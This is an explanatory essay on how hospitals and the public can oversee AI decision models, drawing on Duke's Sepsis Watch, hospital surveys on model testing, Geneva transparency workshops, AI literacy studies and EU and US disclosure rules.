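A hospital that asks a vendor for results from a second site needs someone who can judge those results, but not every doctor needs that skill. One proposal is to teach most clinicians the basics and rely on a few translators, who explain clinical needs to data scientists and a model's behaviour and limits to clinicians. The translators could be nurses, data scientists who have spent enough time on the wards, or doctors trained to the expert tier that Schubert and colleagues propose.

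Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch to warn of sepsis in its emergency department. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the two years of work before the system's launch in November 2018. Doctors, nurses and project managers shared the work of translating between clinicians and data scientists, and a team of nurses took the model's output to the doctors.

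### From choosing the problem to withdrawing the model

Translators start work before a model exists, by finding out what is going wrong. Duke's team found that 68% of sepsis appeared within 24 hours of a patient's arrival in the emergency department, so they started in that department. They also found that patients often received some of the recommended tests and treatments, but staff often didn't complete the follow-up items due after three and six hours. An alert alone would not have solved this, so the team added lists that tracked each patient's treatment.

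The next task is to check the labels. At Duke, clinicians from several specialties chose the measurements, thresholds and time windows that defined sepsis, instead of using billing codes, as Epic's developers had.

Then someone has to set the threshold for an alert. Suppose an emergency department sees 200 patients a day, 13 of whom develop sepsis, and a nurse needs 20 minutes to review each flagged patient's record and phone a doctor.

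| Threshold | Patients flagged | Sepsis cases among them | Nurse's time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 6 | 2 h 40 min |
| Medium | 20 | 9 | 6 h 40 min |
| Low | 40 | 11 | 13 h 20 min |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds 80 minutes of the nurse's time for each extra case, and lowering it from medium to low adds 200. A data scientist can work out how many patients each threshold would flag, but needs the ward staff to say how long a call takes and what the nurse would otherwise be doing.

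The team at Duke agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. They ran the model silently for three months, and clinical leaders checked the threshold by reviewing 50 high-risk cases after a three-day delay. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and about 7 were at high risk, together about one patient every 70 minutes.

Translators also write the instructions for use. Members of the Duke team proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label in 2020, similar to the label on a medicine. The label summarises what a model predicts, how accurate it has been, how to use it and when not to. The entries below show what one could contain, and are based on published descriptions of Sepsis Watch rather than copied from Duke's label.

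| Heading | Possible entry for Sepsis Watch |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The chance that a patient will meet the criteria for sepsis in the next four hours |
| Patients | Adults who arrive through the emergency department, until they leave hospital or enter intensive care |
| Inputs | Medical history, vital signs, test results and drugs, including tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect infection |
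| Directions | Review the record, then discuss the patient with the emergency doctor, who decides |
| Warnings | Developers did not train the model for intensive care. A high score is not a diagnosis |

A doctor reading the entry on inputs would learn that a high score may partly reflect her own suspicion. A full label would also need local accuracy figures, a date and a version number, and someone would have to update it whenever the model changed.

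Duke's nurses trained in person on a test version of Sepsis Watch with invented patients, and reviewed the diagnosis and treatment of sepsis. The emergency doctors heard about the system in meetings and by email. According to Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, the team taught both groups how the model's overall performance compared with other methods, and showed them cases in which it could have detected sepsis hours before a clinical diagnosis. These examples may build trust, but they don't teach staff to recognise a wrong score. The team also called Sepsis Watch a "tool" and never used "artificial intelligence" with staff. This may have avoided some resistance, but it also gave doctors who had taken a course on the limits of AI less reason to apply what they had learned.

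After the launch, translators collect complaints. The nurses' tablet had a link to a two-minute survey, and staff could also raise problems at regular meetings. At first, the nurses relied on the charge nurse who managed intake to pass on their reports of unfinished treatments, but the team soon had them call the bedside nurse directly.

The last task is to ask for the model to be changed or withdrawn, and Duke's arrangements for it look weakest. A committee of doctors, nurses and administrators approved changes. Its first stated goal was to promote use of the app, and none of its four goals was to decide when to stop using it. Its weekly reports covered how many patients the system had listed and whether they had received treatment on time, but not how many cases of sepsis the model had missed. Engineers monitored the model's inputs and outputs, which could reveal a broken data feed or a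 change in the patients. But the committee would also have needed a count of missed cases, and a limit agreed in advance, to know when to withdraw the model.

### The nurses who made the phone calls

Duke's earlier automatic alerts had caused alarm fatigue without improving patients' outcomes. The team therefore gave Sepsis Watch to the rapid response nurses, who have critical care experience and help with urgent cases throughout the hospital. One nurse per shift monitored the emergency department remotely on a tablet. When the system flagged a patient, the nurse read the record and phoned the emergency doctor in charge. If the doctor agreed that the patient probably had sepsis, the nurse tracked the treatment until it was complete.

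Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. The nurses had rarely worked with the doctors before and had to learn how to make their calls welcome. They discussed several patients in one call, avoided calling at the end of a shift and asked whether the doctor was free. Some began with details from the patient's record to show that they had done more than read a score off a screen. The nurses thought the role required clinical judgement, knowledge of sepsis and confidence with senior doctors, but not strong computer skills.

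The doctors said calls got their attention in a way that pop-up alerts didn't, but they also found the calls disruptive. One doctor said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he would get a Sepsis Watch call about an hour later. Duke's developers had deliberately included doctors' actions as inputs because this made the predictions more accurate. Critics found the same shortcut in the first Epic model. After the interviews, the team stopped requiring calls once a doctor had started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis. This presumably removed many pointless calls, but it didn't make the remaining warnings any earlier.

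The nurses couldn't explain the model, which is part of a translator's job. Doctors asked them why a patient who looked well had a high score, but the system didn't show the reasons for its scores. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a WIRED article. Some nurses also waited for more information to appear in the record before calling, which used up part of the time an early warning was supposed to save.

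In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) call what the nurses did "repair work". They argue that a new system breaks existing working relationships, and that someone has to mend them before the system can be useful. At Duke, nurses were now phoning doctors about patients the nurses had never seen, which reversed the usual direction of advice. The nurses had to manage the difference in rank and the feelings that came with it.

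Elish and Watkins say that this work is often hidden and undervalued because people who write about AI credit its designers. They connect this to a tendency to value elite and typically masculine work. The way Duke measured the project may also have contributed. Its weekly reports covered patients and treatments but not tactful calls, so a manager looking for savings could easily conclude that the software was doing everything.

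### What the studies of Duke can show

Watching people at work can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about in a survey. Elish (2018) based an earlier paper on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation at Duke, and PS News (2023) describes the research with Watkins as a two-year study. This work is good evidence that Sepsis Watch depended on the nurses' skill, but it can't show how often this is true elsewhere. Duke had its own data scientists, strong support from senior managers and nurses who could take on the extra work.

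The studies also do not show whether the nurses improved oversight. To measure this, researchers would have to count how many false alerts the nurses recognised and how many correct ones they persuaded doctors to take seriously, then compare the results with what happens when alerts go straight to doctors. The nurses believed the system had improved sepsis detection, but the doctors were less positive. One doctor remembered at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

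The studies were not entirely independent either. Elish co-wrote Duke's own account, and 4 of the 15 clinicians Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped design the system. People who helped build a system may be slow to criticise it, although the doctors in particular seem to have spoken freely.

Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two community hospitals in June 2019. The WIRED article, written when Elish and Watkins's report was new, described the system as still in use and gave the nurses much of the credit. Sendak and colleagues presented no results for patients and planned to compare treatment before and after the launch. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, nevertheless credits the system with better treatment, citing figures that Duke measured before the launch, such as the 62% of patients who received antibiotics within three hours.

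The same review describes a later test of the model on records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health. Such a test can show whether the predictions transfer to new patients, but not whether nurses at another hospital could get its doctors to act on them.

### Where hospitals lack people to test models

Duke largely trained its translators on the job, with doctors learning to evaluate models while data scientists learned about sepsis. The UK's NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI is more formal and gives clinicians part of their working week for a year to help put AI tools into use. They need this protected time because a doctor with a full clinic can't also test a model. A good evaluation of the fellowship would check whether fellows' hospitals find more faults in their models, and fix them sooner, than similar hospitals without a fellow. The number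 of fellows who finish would be a poor measure of oversight.

Surveys don't count translators, but they show how many hospitals do one of their main tasks, testing a model on local patients. Paige Nong and colleagues published national figures for the US in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. The study found that 61% evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

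*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) has newer figures. Its percentages are shares of the hospitals that used predictive models.

| Hospital's answer | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked all or most models, 2023 | 63% | 44% | No question |
| Checked all or most models, 2024 | 71% | 57% | 58% |
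| Checked some or a few models, 2024 | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Did not know, 2024 | 15% | 21% | 18% |

The improvement in one year is substantial, but the last row is worrying. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer, and at about one hospital in five that person didn't know whether anyone had checked the models for bias. Some other department may have done so, but a nurse with doubts about an alert would then have trouble finding out whom to ask.

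Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed the same 2024 survey but counted a wider group of hospitals, and their figures are somewhat lower. They found that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three kinds of check on most or all of them, while 32.6% did none of the three that widely. Of this second group, 28% were already using an LLM inside their record system.

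These surveys probably make testing look more common than it is. Only about half of hospitals replied in 2024, and although the researchers adjusted for differences such as size, hospitals that test their models may have been more willing to answer. A hospital could also answer yes on the basis of anything from a careful comparison of patient groups to a quick look at one overall figure.

Hospitals were more likely to test their predictive models if they built their own, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A hospital that builds models already employs people who can test them, so hospitals that buy a finished product are the most likely to need a translator but lack one.

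Responsibility for the testing also varies. In the survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 66% of hospitals named a special committee or task force and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one group. Sharing responsibility could bring clinical and technical knowledge together, or it could lead each group to assume that another had done the testing.

Certification may give hospitals a reason to fill the gap. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026. Its standards cover monitoring, validation and staff training, but certification is voluntary, so hospitals without the staff can choose not to apply.

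### Cost, turnover and authority

Sendak and colleagues estimate that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the students and trainees who helped. That is between four and five people working full time for a year. Much of that time went into building a new model and the systems to run it, which Duke has since used for other projects, so a hospital that buys a model would need far less staff time. But a small hospital may not have anyone to spare. The review *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found several papers reporting a lack of dedicated staff to train and validate AI in rural settings.

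Hospitals could share some of the work. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable*, Nigam Shah proposes common procedures that let each hospital train and evaluate models on its own patients. Several small hospitals could also jointly employ one translator. Common procedures save each hospital from designing its own test, but someone still has to run the test and decide what to do if the model fails. A hospital that can't find anyone to do this has a good reason not to install the model.

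Relying on a few people is also risky, because they can leave. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, lists staff turnover among the factors that worsen a shortage of trained people. Duke partly avoided this problem by passing the tablet to another nurse at the end of every 12-hour shift, so that many nurses learned the role. It would be harder to replace the people who knew why the threshold was set where it was. A written record of each decision and the reason for it would help their successors.

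The objection about authority is harder to answer with better planning alone. Duke's nurses could raise a concern, but they left the decision to the doctor, who could see the patient. One nurse said she didn't argue if the doctor wasn't worried about sepsis. Deferring is often sensible, but it could leave a nurse who rightly believed an alert in the moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision the doctor made.

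Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis flag for an elderly woman who had just arrived at a Nevada hospital with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, so the model's output reached him as an instruction from a colleague in charge. A nurse in his position needs permission to pause and ask for a doctor, even if he understands that the model can be wrong.

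A hospital could reduce both problems by letting the nurse call a second doctor and by giving nurses seats on the committee that can suspend the model. Neither measure requires the nurse to overrule the treating doctor.

If a hospital has translators, other clinicians may think they no longer need to learn anything. The doctors at Duke made the final decisions but told Sandhu and colleagues that they didn't know enough to assess the model. They asked the nurses, who didn't know enough either. A translator therefore can't replace basic teaching for the people who make the decisions.

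But translators could make that teaching more useful. Several of the doctors asked to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the model had caught. A translator could provide these cases, as well as cases where the doctor was right and the model was wrong. Doctors would then learn where this particular model tends to fail.

### Six workshops in Geneva

A hospital can bring clinicians and technical staff together instead of relying on a go-between. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, tried this at Geneva University Hospitals to find out what staff and patients need to know about an AI system before they would accept its use. Their panel of 31 included 11 health professionals, four software developers, three medical students and six patients, carers or parents. Between 20 and 29 people attended each of six workshops,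 where they met in small mixed groups for about an hour.

Each workshop built on the one before:

1. Participants wrote down what they liked and disliked about AI and what they wanted to know about it, without any introduction to the subject.
2. They sorted 26 possible requirements into essential, useful and minor, and the researchers kept 18.
3. They rated how much transparency they would need in five situations, from a chatbot for patients to a system that recommends treatment.
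4. They heard a briefing of up to 20 minutes on methods of explaining AI and their limits, then rated the same situations again.
5. They put questions to lawyers, for example about liability.
6. They voted on specific solutions and suggested changes.

In the second workshop, 84% of participants rated the ability to ask for a human review of an automated decision as essential, more than any other item. Explaining the main factors behind an output, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence were each rated essential by 68%. Participants wanted more transparency from systems that affected treatment more directly. In the last workshop, the groups accepted 79 of 151 proposals without changes. They rejected two, including a proposal to record the AI's involvement in the patient's prescription or care plan.

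The briefing made no detectable difference to the ratings. The averages moved by at most 0.25 on a 10-point scale, while individual answers typically differed from the average by 2 to 4 points. Bjelogrlic and colleagues reasonably conclude that teaching people about the technology is no substitute for making systems transparent. But the result isn't evidence that teaching fails to improve oversight, because someone could want exactly the same information after a lesson and be much better at using it. The researchers measured what people said they wanted, and acknowledge that they did not test how people relied on a real system. They also note that the participants were volunteers, the briefing was short and one hospital's priorities may not apply elsewhere.

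The workshops have practical advantages over a single translator. Six hours with about 25 people takes about 150 hours of participants' time, a small fraction of what Sepsis Watch took, although preparing the sessions and analysing the results would add a lot. The knowledge also doesn't disappear when one person changes jobs. And patients took part, whereas Sandhu and colleagues interviewed only clinicians.

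A panel that meets six times can help with early tasks, such as choosing the problem and deciding what the instructions should contain. However, later tasks, such as phoning a doctor about a patient at night or noticing that the alerts have become less accurate over two months, need someone on duty. The panel's favourite safeguard, human review at a patient's request, also needs such a person, because a review helps the patient little if the reviewer can't tell when the model is wrong.

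## Teaching the public when AI shapes decisions

People can question, refuse or appeal a decision about treatment, a welfare benefit or a mortgage only if they know a model had a part in it. Voters also can't easily judge rules for systems they have never noticed. The public's task is narrower than a clinician's. A patient has to know that the model may have made a mistake and get someone else to check, but she doesn't have to find the mistake herself.

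Proposals for informing the public often don't distinguish between general courses, notices and explanations. A course teaches how AI works and fails. A notice tells a person that a model was used in her own case, and an explanation tells her why the result came out as it did. If a bank uses a model to help decide to refuse a man a loan, a course could teach him that lenders use such models, and a notice would tell him that his own lender did. An explanation might reveal that the model counted a missed payment in 2023 against him, and if he missed no payment that year, he could then prove the bank wrong. But he probably won't ask for an explanation unless a notice or a strong suspicion prompts him.

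### Uses of AI that people have heard of

Most people now know that AI is around them. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults reported by King's College London, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 48% had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and 36% said they interacted with it at least several times a day.

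That 36% can include only the AI that people notice. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. None of the common answers that Gottfried and colleagues list is a system that scores or ranks people. A claimant has less chance to notice AI than someone typing to a chatbot, because she never sees the model that scores her claim.

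The best evidence on these less visible systems comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, ran with the Alan Turing Institute. In October and November 2024, the institutes asked 3,513 UK adults whether they had heard of eight specific uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% |
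| General-purpose LLMs | 61% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% |
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | 24% |
| Judging eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% |

Loan and welfare assessments were already in use, but driverless cars were not yet part of everyday life. Awareness of both assessments had barely changed since the previous survey in 2022–23. The researchers asked about personal experience only for LLMs and mental health chatbots, because people would probably struggle to say whether they had experienced the other uses.

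In the same survey, 61% said that information on how AI systems made decisions about them would make them more comfortable with AI, and 65% said the same of procedures for appealing those decisions. These answers are about comfort, so they don't show how many people would read the information or appeal.

Evidence about patients is thinner. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) cites a review of patients' views on medical imaging in which many did not know that AI was part of their care. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 64% of people worried that professionals would rely too much on AI when assessing cancer risk, even though they saw this as one of the more beneficial uses. Digital Watch's *Americans fear AI will weaken creativity and human connections* reports a Pew survey of over 5,000 US adults in which three-quarters thought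 it important to be able to recognise AI-generated content, but most doubted that they could.

An older Pew survey tested whether people could recognize AI instead of asking them to rate their own ability. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, gave 11,004 US adults six multiple-choice questions in December 2022, and 30% got all six right. On the hardest question, about which email feature uses AI, 51% correctly chose the sorting of spam. With four options, a person who guesses is right a quarter of the time, so if everyone who didn't know the answer had guessed, about 35% would have known it. Some chose "not sure" instead, so the true figure is between 35% and 51%.

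Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% answered all six questions correctly, compared with 14% of those with no more than a high school education. The gap between people with upper and lower incomes was about as wide (52% and 15%). People on low incomes are more likely to claim welfare benefits, so the people an eligibility model affects most may be the least likely to suspect that it exists.

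### A free course for a whole country

Finland made the best-known attempt to teach the general public. In 2018, the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched Elements of AI, a free online course, aiming to reach 1% of Finns, or about 55,000 people. They later offered it across the EU in many languages. The course requires no programming and covers what counts as AI, how programs search for solutions, probability, machine learning, neural networks and AI's effects on society. The part on probability teaches Bayes' rule, which a doctor needs to work out how likely a patient is to have sepsis when a model has not raised an alert.

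The organisers advertise more than a million sign-ups worldwide, but the course takes many hours to finish, and free online courses usually lose most of their participants. If one in ten finished, a million sign-ups would still produce 100,000 graduates. The organisers say about 40% of participants are women, a much higher share than in most computing courses.

The course is voluntary, so it may mainly reach people already curious about AI. There seems to be no published trial of what its graduates do when a model makes a decision about them. The course could help graduates word a complaint, but they would still need to find out that they had grounds for one.

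Teaching people how LLMs work may be particularly hard. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that compared interactive lessons with the same material on a static page and with no lesson. The interactive lessons improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on LLMs fell in every group.

A lesson about one familiar system may be easier to use than a survey of the whole field. In *Developing Self-Advocacy Skills through Machine Learning Education*, Register and Spiro (2022) used Facebook users' own data to teach them a common method of choosing which advertisements to show people. The method records each user's interests as ones and zeros, finds the friend whose list is most similar, and recommends that friend's other interests. If two people have seven interests each and share five, their similarity is 5/7, or about 0.71,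 and each may see advertisements based on the other's remaining two. Participants downloaded the interests Facebook had recorded for them, picked seven, and worked out what the method would recommend to them based on invented friends.

The lesson improved understanding among both novices and people experienced in data science. Participants who understood the method better were more likely to mention how it worked when they wrote about its possible harms. Including such an explanation could make a complaint more effective. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might think that she sees diet advertisements only because of what she clicks on, and blame herself. If she knows the advertisements can also come from her friends' interests, she can ask Facebook to stop using those. But Register and Spiro studied what people wrote, not whether complaints changed anything, and participants who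 understood the method better may simply have written fuller answers.

### What organisations have to tell people

The legal duties to inform people are limited. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty covers a hospital's chatbot, but not a model that scores patients in the background.

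Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that they are using it. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. Annex III includes systems that assess eligibility for welfare benefits, evaluate creditworthiness or triage emergency patients. Most diagnostic software is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device rather than through Annex III, so neither requirement covers it.

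The duty in Article 26 is among those postponed to December 2027. Article 86 probably has little practical effect before then, because it depends on the same classification. As with any right to an explanation, the person also has to ask for one.

Under an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have had the right since 2018 to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that are fully automated. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied this right in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula would not be enough of an explanation, and that showing how different personal data would have changed the result might help. But if an employee makes a real decision after seeing the score, the decision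 is no longer fully automated and this right may not apply.

In the US, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person since January 2025 when a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write to a patient about clinical matters. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt. So are messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed, but a doctor who skims a drafted reply at the end of a shift may miss a hallucination, and the patient then has no sign that she should check it. Texas has had a broader rule since January 2026, which requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in their treatment.

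The differences are easiest to see for a patient whom a sepsis model has scored.

| Rule | Would she have to be told? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | No, because she doesn't interact with the model |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Only if the model counts as emergency triage, and not before December 2027 |
| California, AB 3030 | No, because the score isn't a message to her |
| Texas | Probably, though in an emergency the notice can come later |

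Even when a rule applies, organisations have much discretion in how they follow it. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou points out that biobanks, which store health data and samples for research, adopted different consent practices under identical provisions of the GDPR. Similarly, two hospitals could satisfy the same notice rule even if only one of them sent a useful letter.

### A vague notice and a plain one

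In a hypothetical example, a family doctor refers a woman to a heart clinic. A model reads the referral and suggests a routine appointment rather than an urgent one, and a nurse agrees. The clinic could send her this:

> We may use advanced technologies, including artificial intelligence, to support your care. Our clinical team remains responsible for all decisions.

Both sentences may be true, but they don't tell her whether a model took part in her case, and she can do nothing with them. A plain notice might read:

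> A computer program used your doctor's letter and blood tests to suggest a routine appointment. The wait is about 12 weeks. The program did not use your heart tracing. It can be wrong, mostly when the letter leaves out a symptom. Last year, about 1 in 100 patients with a routine appointment turned out to need an urgent one. A nurse, Maria Lund, read your letter on 3 March and agreed with the suggestion. If you get chest pain or become breathless when you walk, and your doctor's letter may not mention it, phone the number below. A heart specialist will read your file without seeing the program's suggestion and reply within two working days. You will keep your place in the queue. If you have severe chest pain, call an ambulance.

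The figure of 1 in 100 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 referrals, of which 100 are urgent. The program and the nurse mark 818 referrals as routine, including 8 that are actually urgent. A developer would probably report that the system misses 8% of urgent cases. But a patient given a routine appointment wants to know the chance that her case is urgent, which is 8 in 818, or about 1%. A notice giving the figure as 8% would frighten her needlessly.

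Telling a patient what the program tends to miss is more useful than giving her the figure. Suppose 5% of patients with a routine appointment phone to object, without knowing what to look for. The specialist reads about 41 files and can expect to find fewer than one of the 8 errors. Now suppose the patients get the plain notice, and half of the 8 whose cases contain errors recognise the missing symptom and phone, along with 5% of the others. The specialist reads about 44 files and could find 4 errors, for almost the same amount of work.

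These figures hold only if people read the letter. Most people click past privacy policies, but a letter about an appointment is more likely to be read because the patient wants the date. If every message from a hospital mentions AI, though, patients will probably start to ignore the notices, as nurses ignore alerts when there are too many. It would make sense to save the detailed notice for decisions that a patient can still change.

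A clinic could test this by sending patients one notice or the other at random, with the same phone number on both. It would later find out which patients had needed an urgent appointment and compare the share of them who phoned in each group. Counting all calls would be a poor measure, because a frightening letter would also produce calls. If the share was 10% with the vague notice and 30% with the plain one, the trial would need about 60 wrongly marked patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If 8 in 818 patients are wrongly marked, the clinic would have to send about 12,000 letters in total.

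### Calibrated trust or distrust

Telling people more about AI could make them less inclined to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies that compared people's objective knowledge about AI, mostly measured with a multiple-choice test, with their inclination to use it. People who knew less were generally more inclined to use AI. Most people expect the opposite, including all 36 insurance executives the researchers asked.

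In one of the studies, 234 students took a 25-question test and rated how much they would use ChatGPT for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submit its text as written). Students who answered ten more questions correctly tended to give ratings about half a point lower. Based on the statistics Tully and colleagues report, literacy accounted for between 0.5% and 10% of the differences in receptivity in this study and the three that followed. The link is real in these samples, but a person's test score is a weak predictor of how willing they are to use AI.

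Tully and colleagues argue that people with lower AI literacy are more inclined to use AI because it seems magical to them. People who don't know how a program can write a love poem are more likely to be in awe of it, and that awe makes them want to use it. They can feel this way without thinking well of AI in other respects. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower literacy thought AI was less capable and were more afraid of its effects on humanity.

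Their last study suggests that knowing more about AI may make people more selective about what they use it for. Some of the 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. The others considered tasks in the same fields that don't seem to need them, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People with higher AI literacy were less inclined to give AI the first kind of task, but more inclined to give it the second.

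Being selective doesn't show that trust is calibrated, because Tully and colleagues sorted the tasks by the qualities each seems to require, not by how well AI does them. An LLM can invent a source, so greater willingness to let AI check sources could even be a sign of over-reliance. The researchers also acknowledge that they measured literacy rather than teaching it, so they can't show that a course would change anyone's receptivity.

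One of the seven studies looks weaker after a reanalysis. It asked 401 online workers how often they had used each of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, and averaged the answers. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, analysed writing assistants such as ChatGPT separately from the other four kinds, which included image generators and health apps. The figures below compare people two standard deviations below the average literacy score with people two above it.

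| Predicted share who had never used the tool | Low literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | 27% | 35% |
| The other four kinds, on average | 50% | 82% |

The difference for writing assistants could easily be due to chance, although it became statistically significant when Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same characteristics as the original study. He concludes that people with lower literacy had tried a wider range of less common tools, rather than being keener on AI in general.

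Careless answers could also produce this pattern. A worker who clicked at random would do badly on the literacy test and have a four-in-five chance of claiming to have used any given tool. Such answers would inflate reported use much more for rare tools than for ChatGPT, which about two-thirds of participants reported using. An attention check at the start of the survey would not catch someone who stopped reading later.

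Surveys of concern about AI don't show that knowing more about it makes people distrust it either. In Pew's 2022 quiz, 31% of those who got every answer right were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 42% of those who got at most two right. The survey company SSRS cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Awareness of AI rose over roughly the same period, but so did the number of AI products and the amount of bad news about them.

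Oversight depends more on whether people object to the right decisions than on whether they like AI. The classroom experiments in Estonia and France had mixed results on this for pupils, and there is no good measure of it for patients. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou uses the term AI health literacy for the skills needed to understand, assess and safely act on AI outputs in healthcare, and reports that no validated test of these skills exists. The leading questionnaire on finding health information online dates from 2006 and relies on people's ratings of their own skills, which they tend to overestimate.

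### Who should carry the burden

Critics can fairly object that educating the public moves work from institutions to citizens. A hospital chooses the model, holds the data and can pay for tests, while a patient has only a letter and may be ill. A notice can also protect the hospital more than the patient. If she doesn't object within two weeks, the hospital can say that she had her chance, much as it might point to a nurse's name on an attendance list. Telling people about AI they can't avoid also doesn't give them a choice.

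Some failures are also invisible to the people they harm. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou describes an American program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs as a stand-in for their needs. Because of existing inequalities, it underestimated the needs of Black patients. Even an honest notice telling a Black patient that her score was just too low for extra help would not have shown her that an equally ill white patient would have scored higher. Somebody had to compare thousands of records to find that out.

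She nevertheless suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that a lack of literacy may have contributed to failures like this one, and proposes teaching patients, clinicians and the people who govern AI. Her example supports teaching the people who govern AI much more strongly than teaching patients, because those who approved the program could have asked what it predicted.

The public seems to want institutions to do most of the overseeing of AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. But The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% of Americans in Pew's February survey distrusted the government to regulate AI, and 59% distrusted companies.

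The best reply to the objection is that patients know things that institutions don't. The woman with the heart referral knows she gets breathless on the stairs, and if the letter left that out, neither the program nor the nurse would have had that information. Only she can report it, and asking her to do so is a small burden. It would be unreasonable to ask her to judge whether the program is well calibrated, and voters don't need that technical knowledge either. People can support strict testing of medicines without knowing any pharmacology, as long as they know medicines can do harm and someone has to approve them. Similarly, for a model that decides on welfare claims, they need to know that it exists, what it decides and who has tested it, which a government could publish on one page.

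Objections also help other patients if the clinic records them. If the specialist changes 4 of 44 decisions in one month and 15 of 50 in another, the clinic has a reason to retest the program, even though none of the patients who phoned could have known anything had changed.
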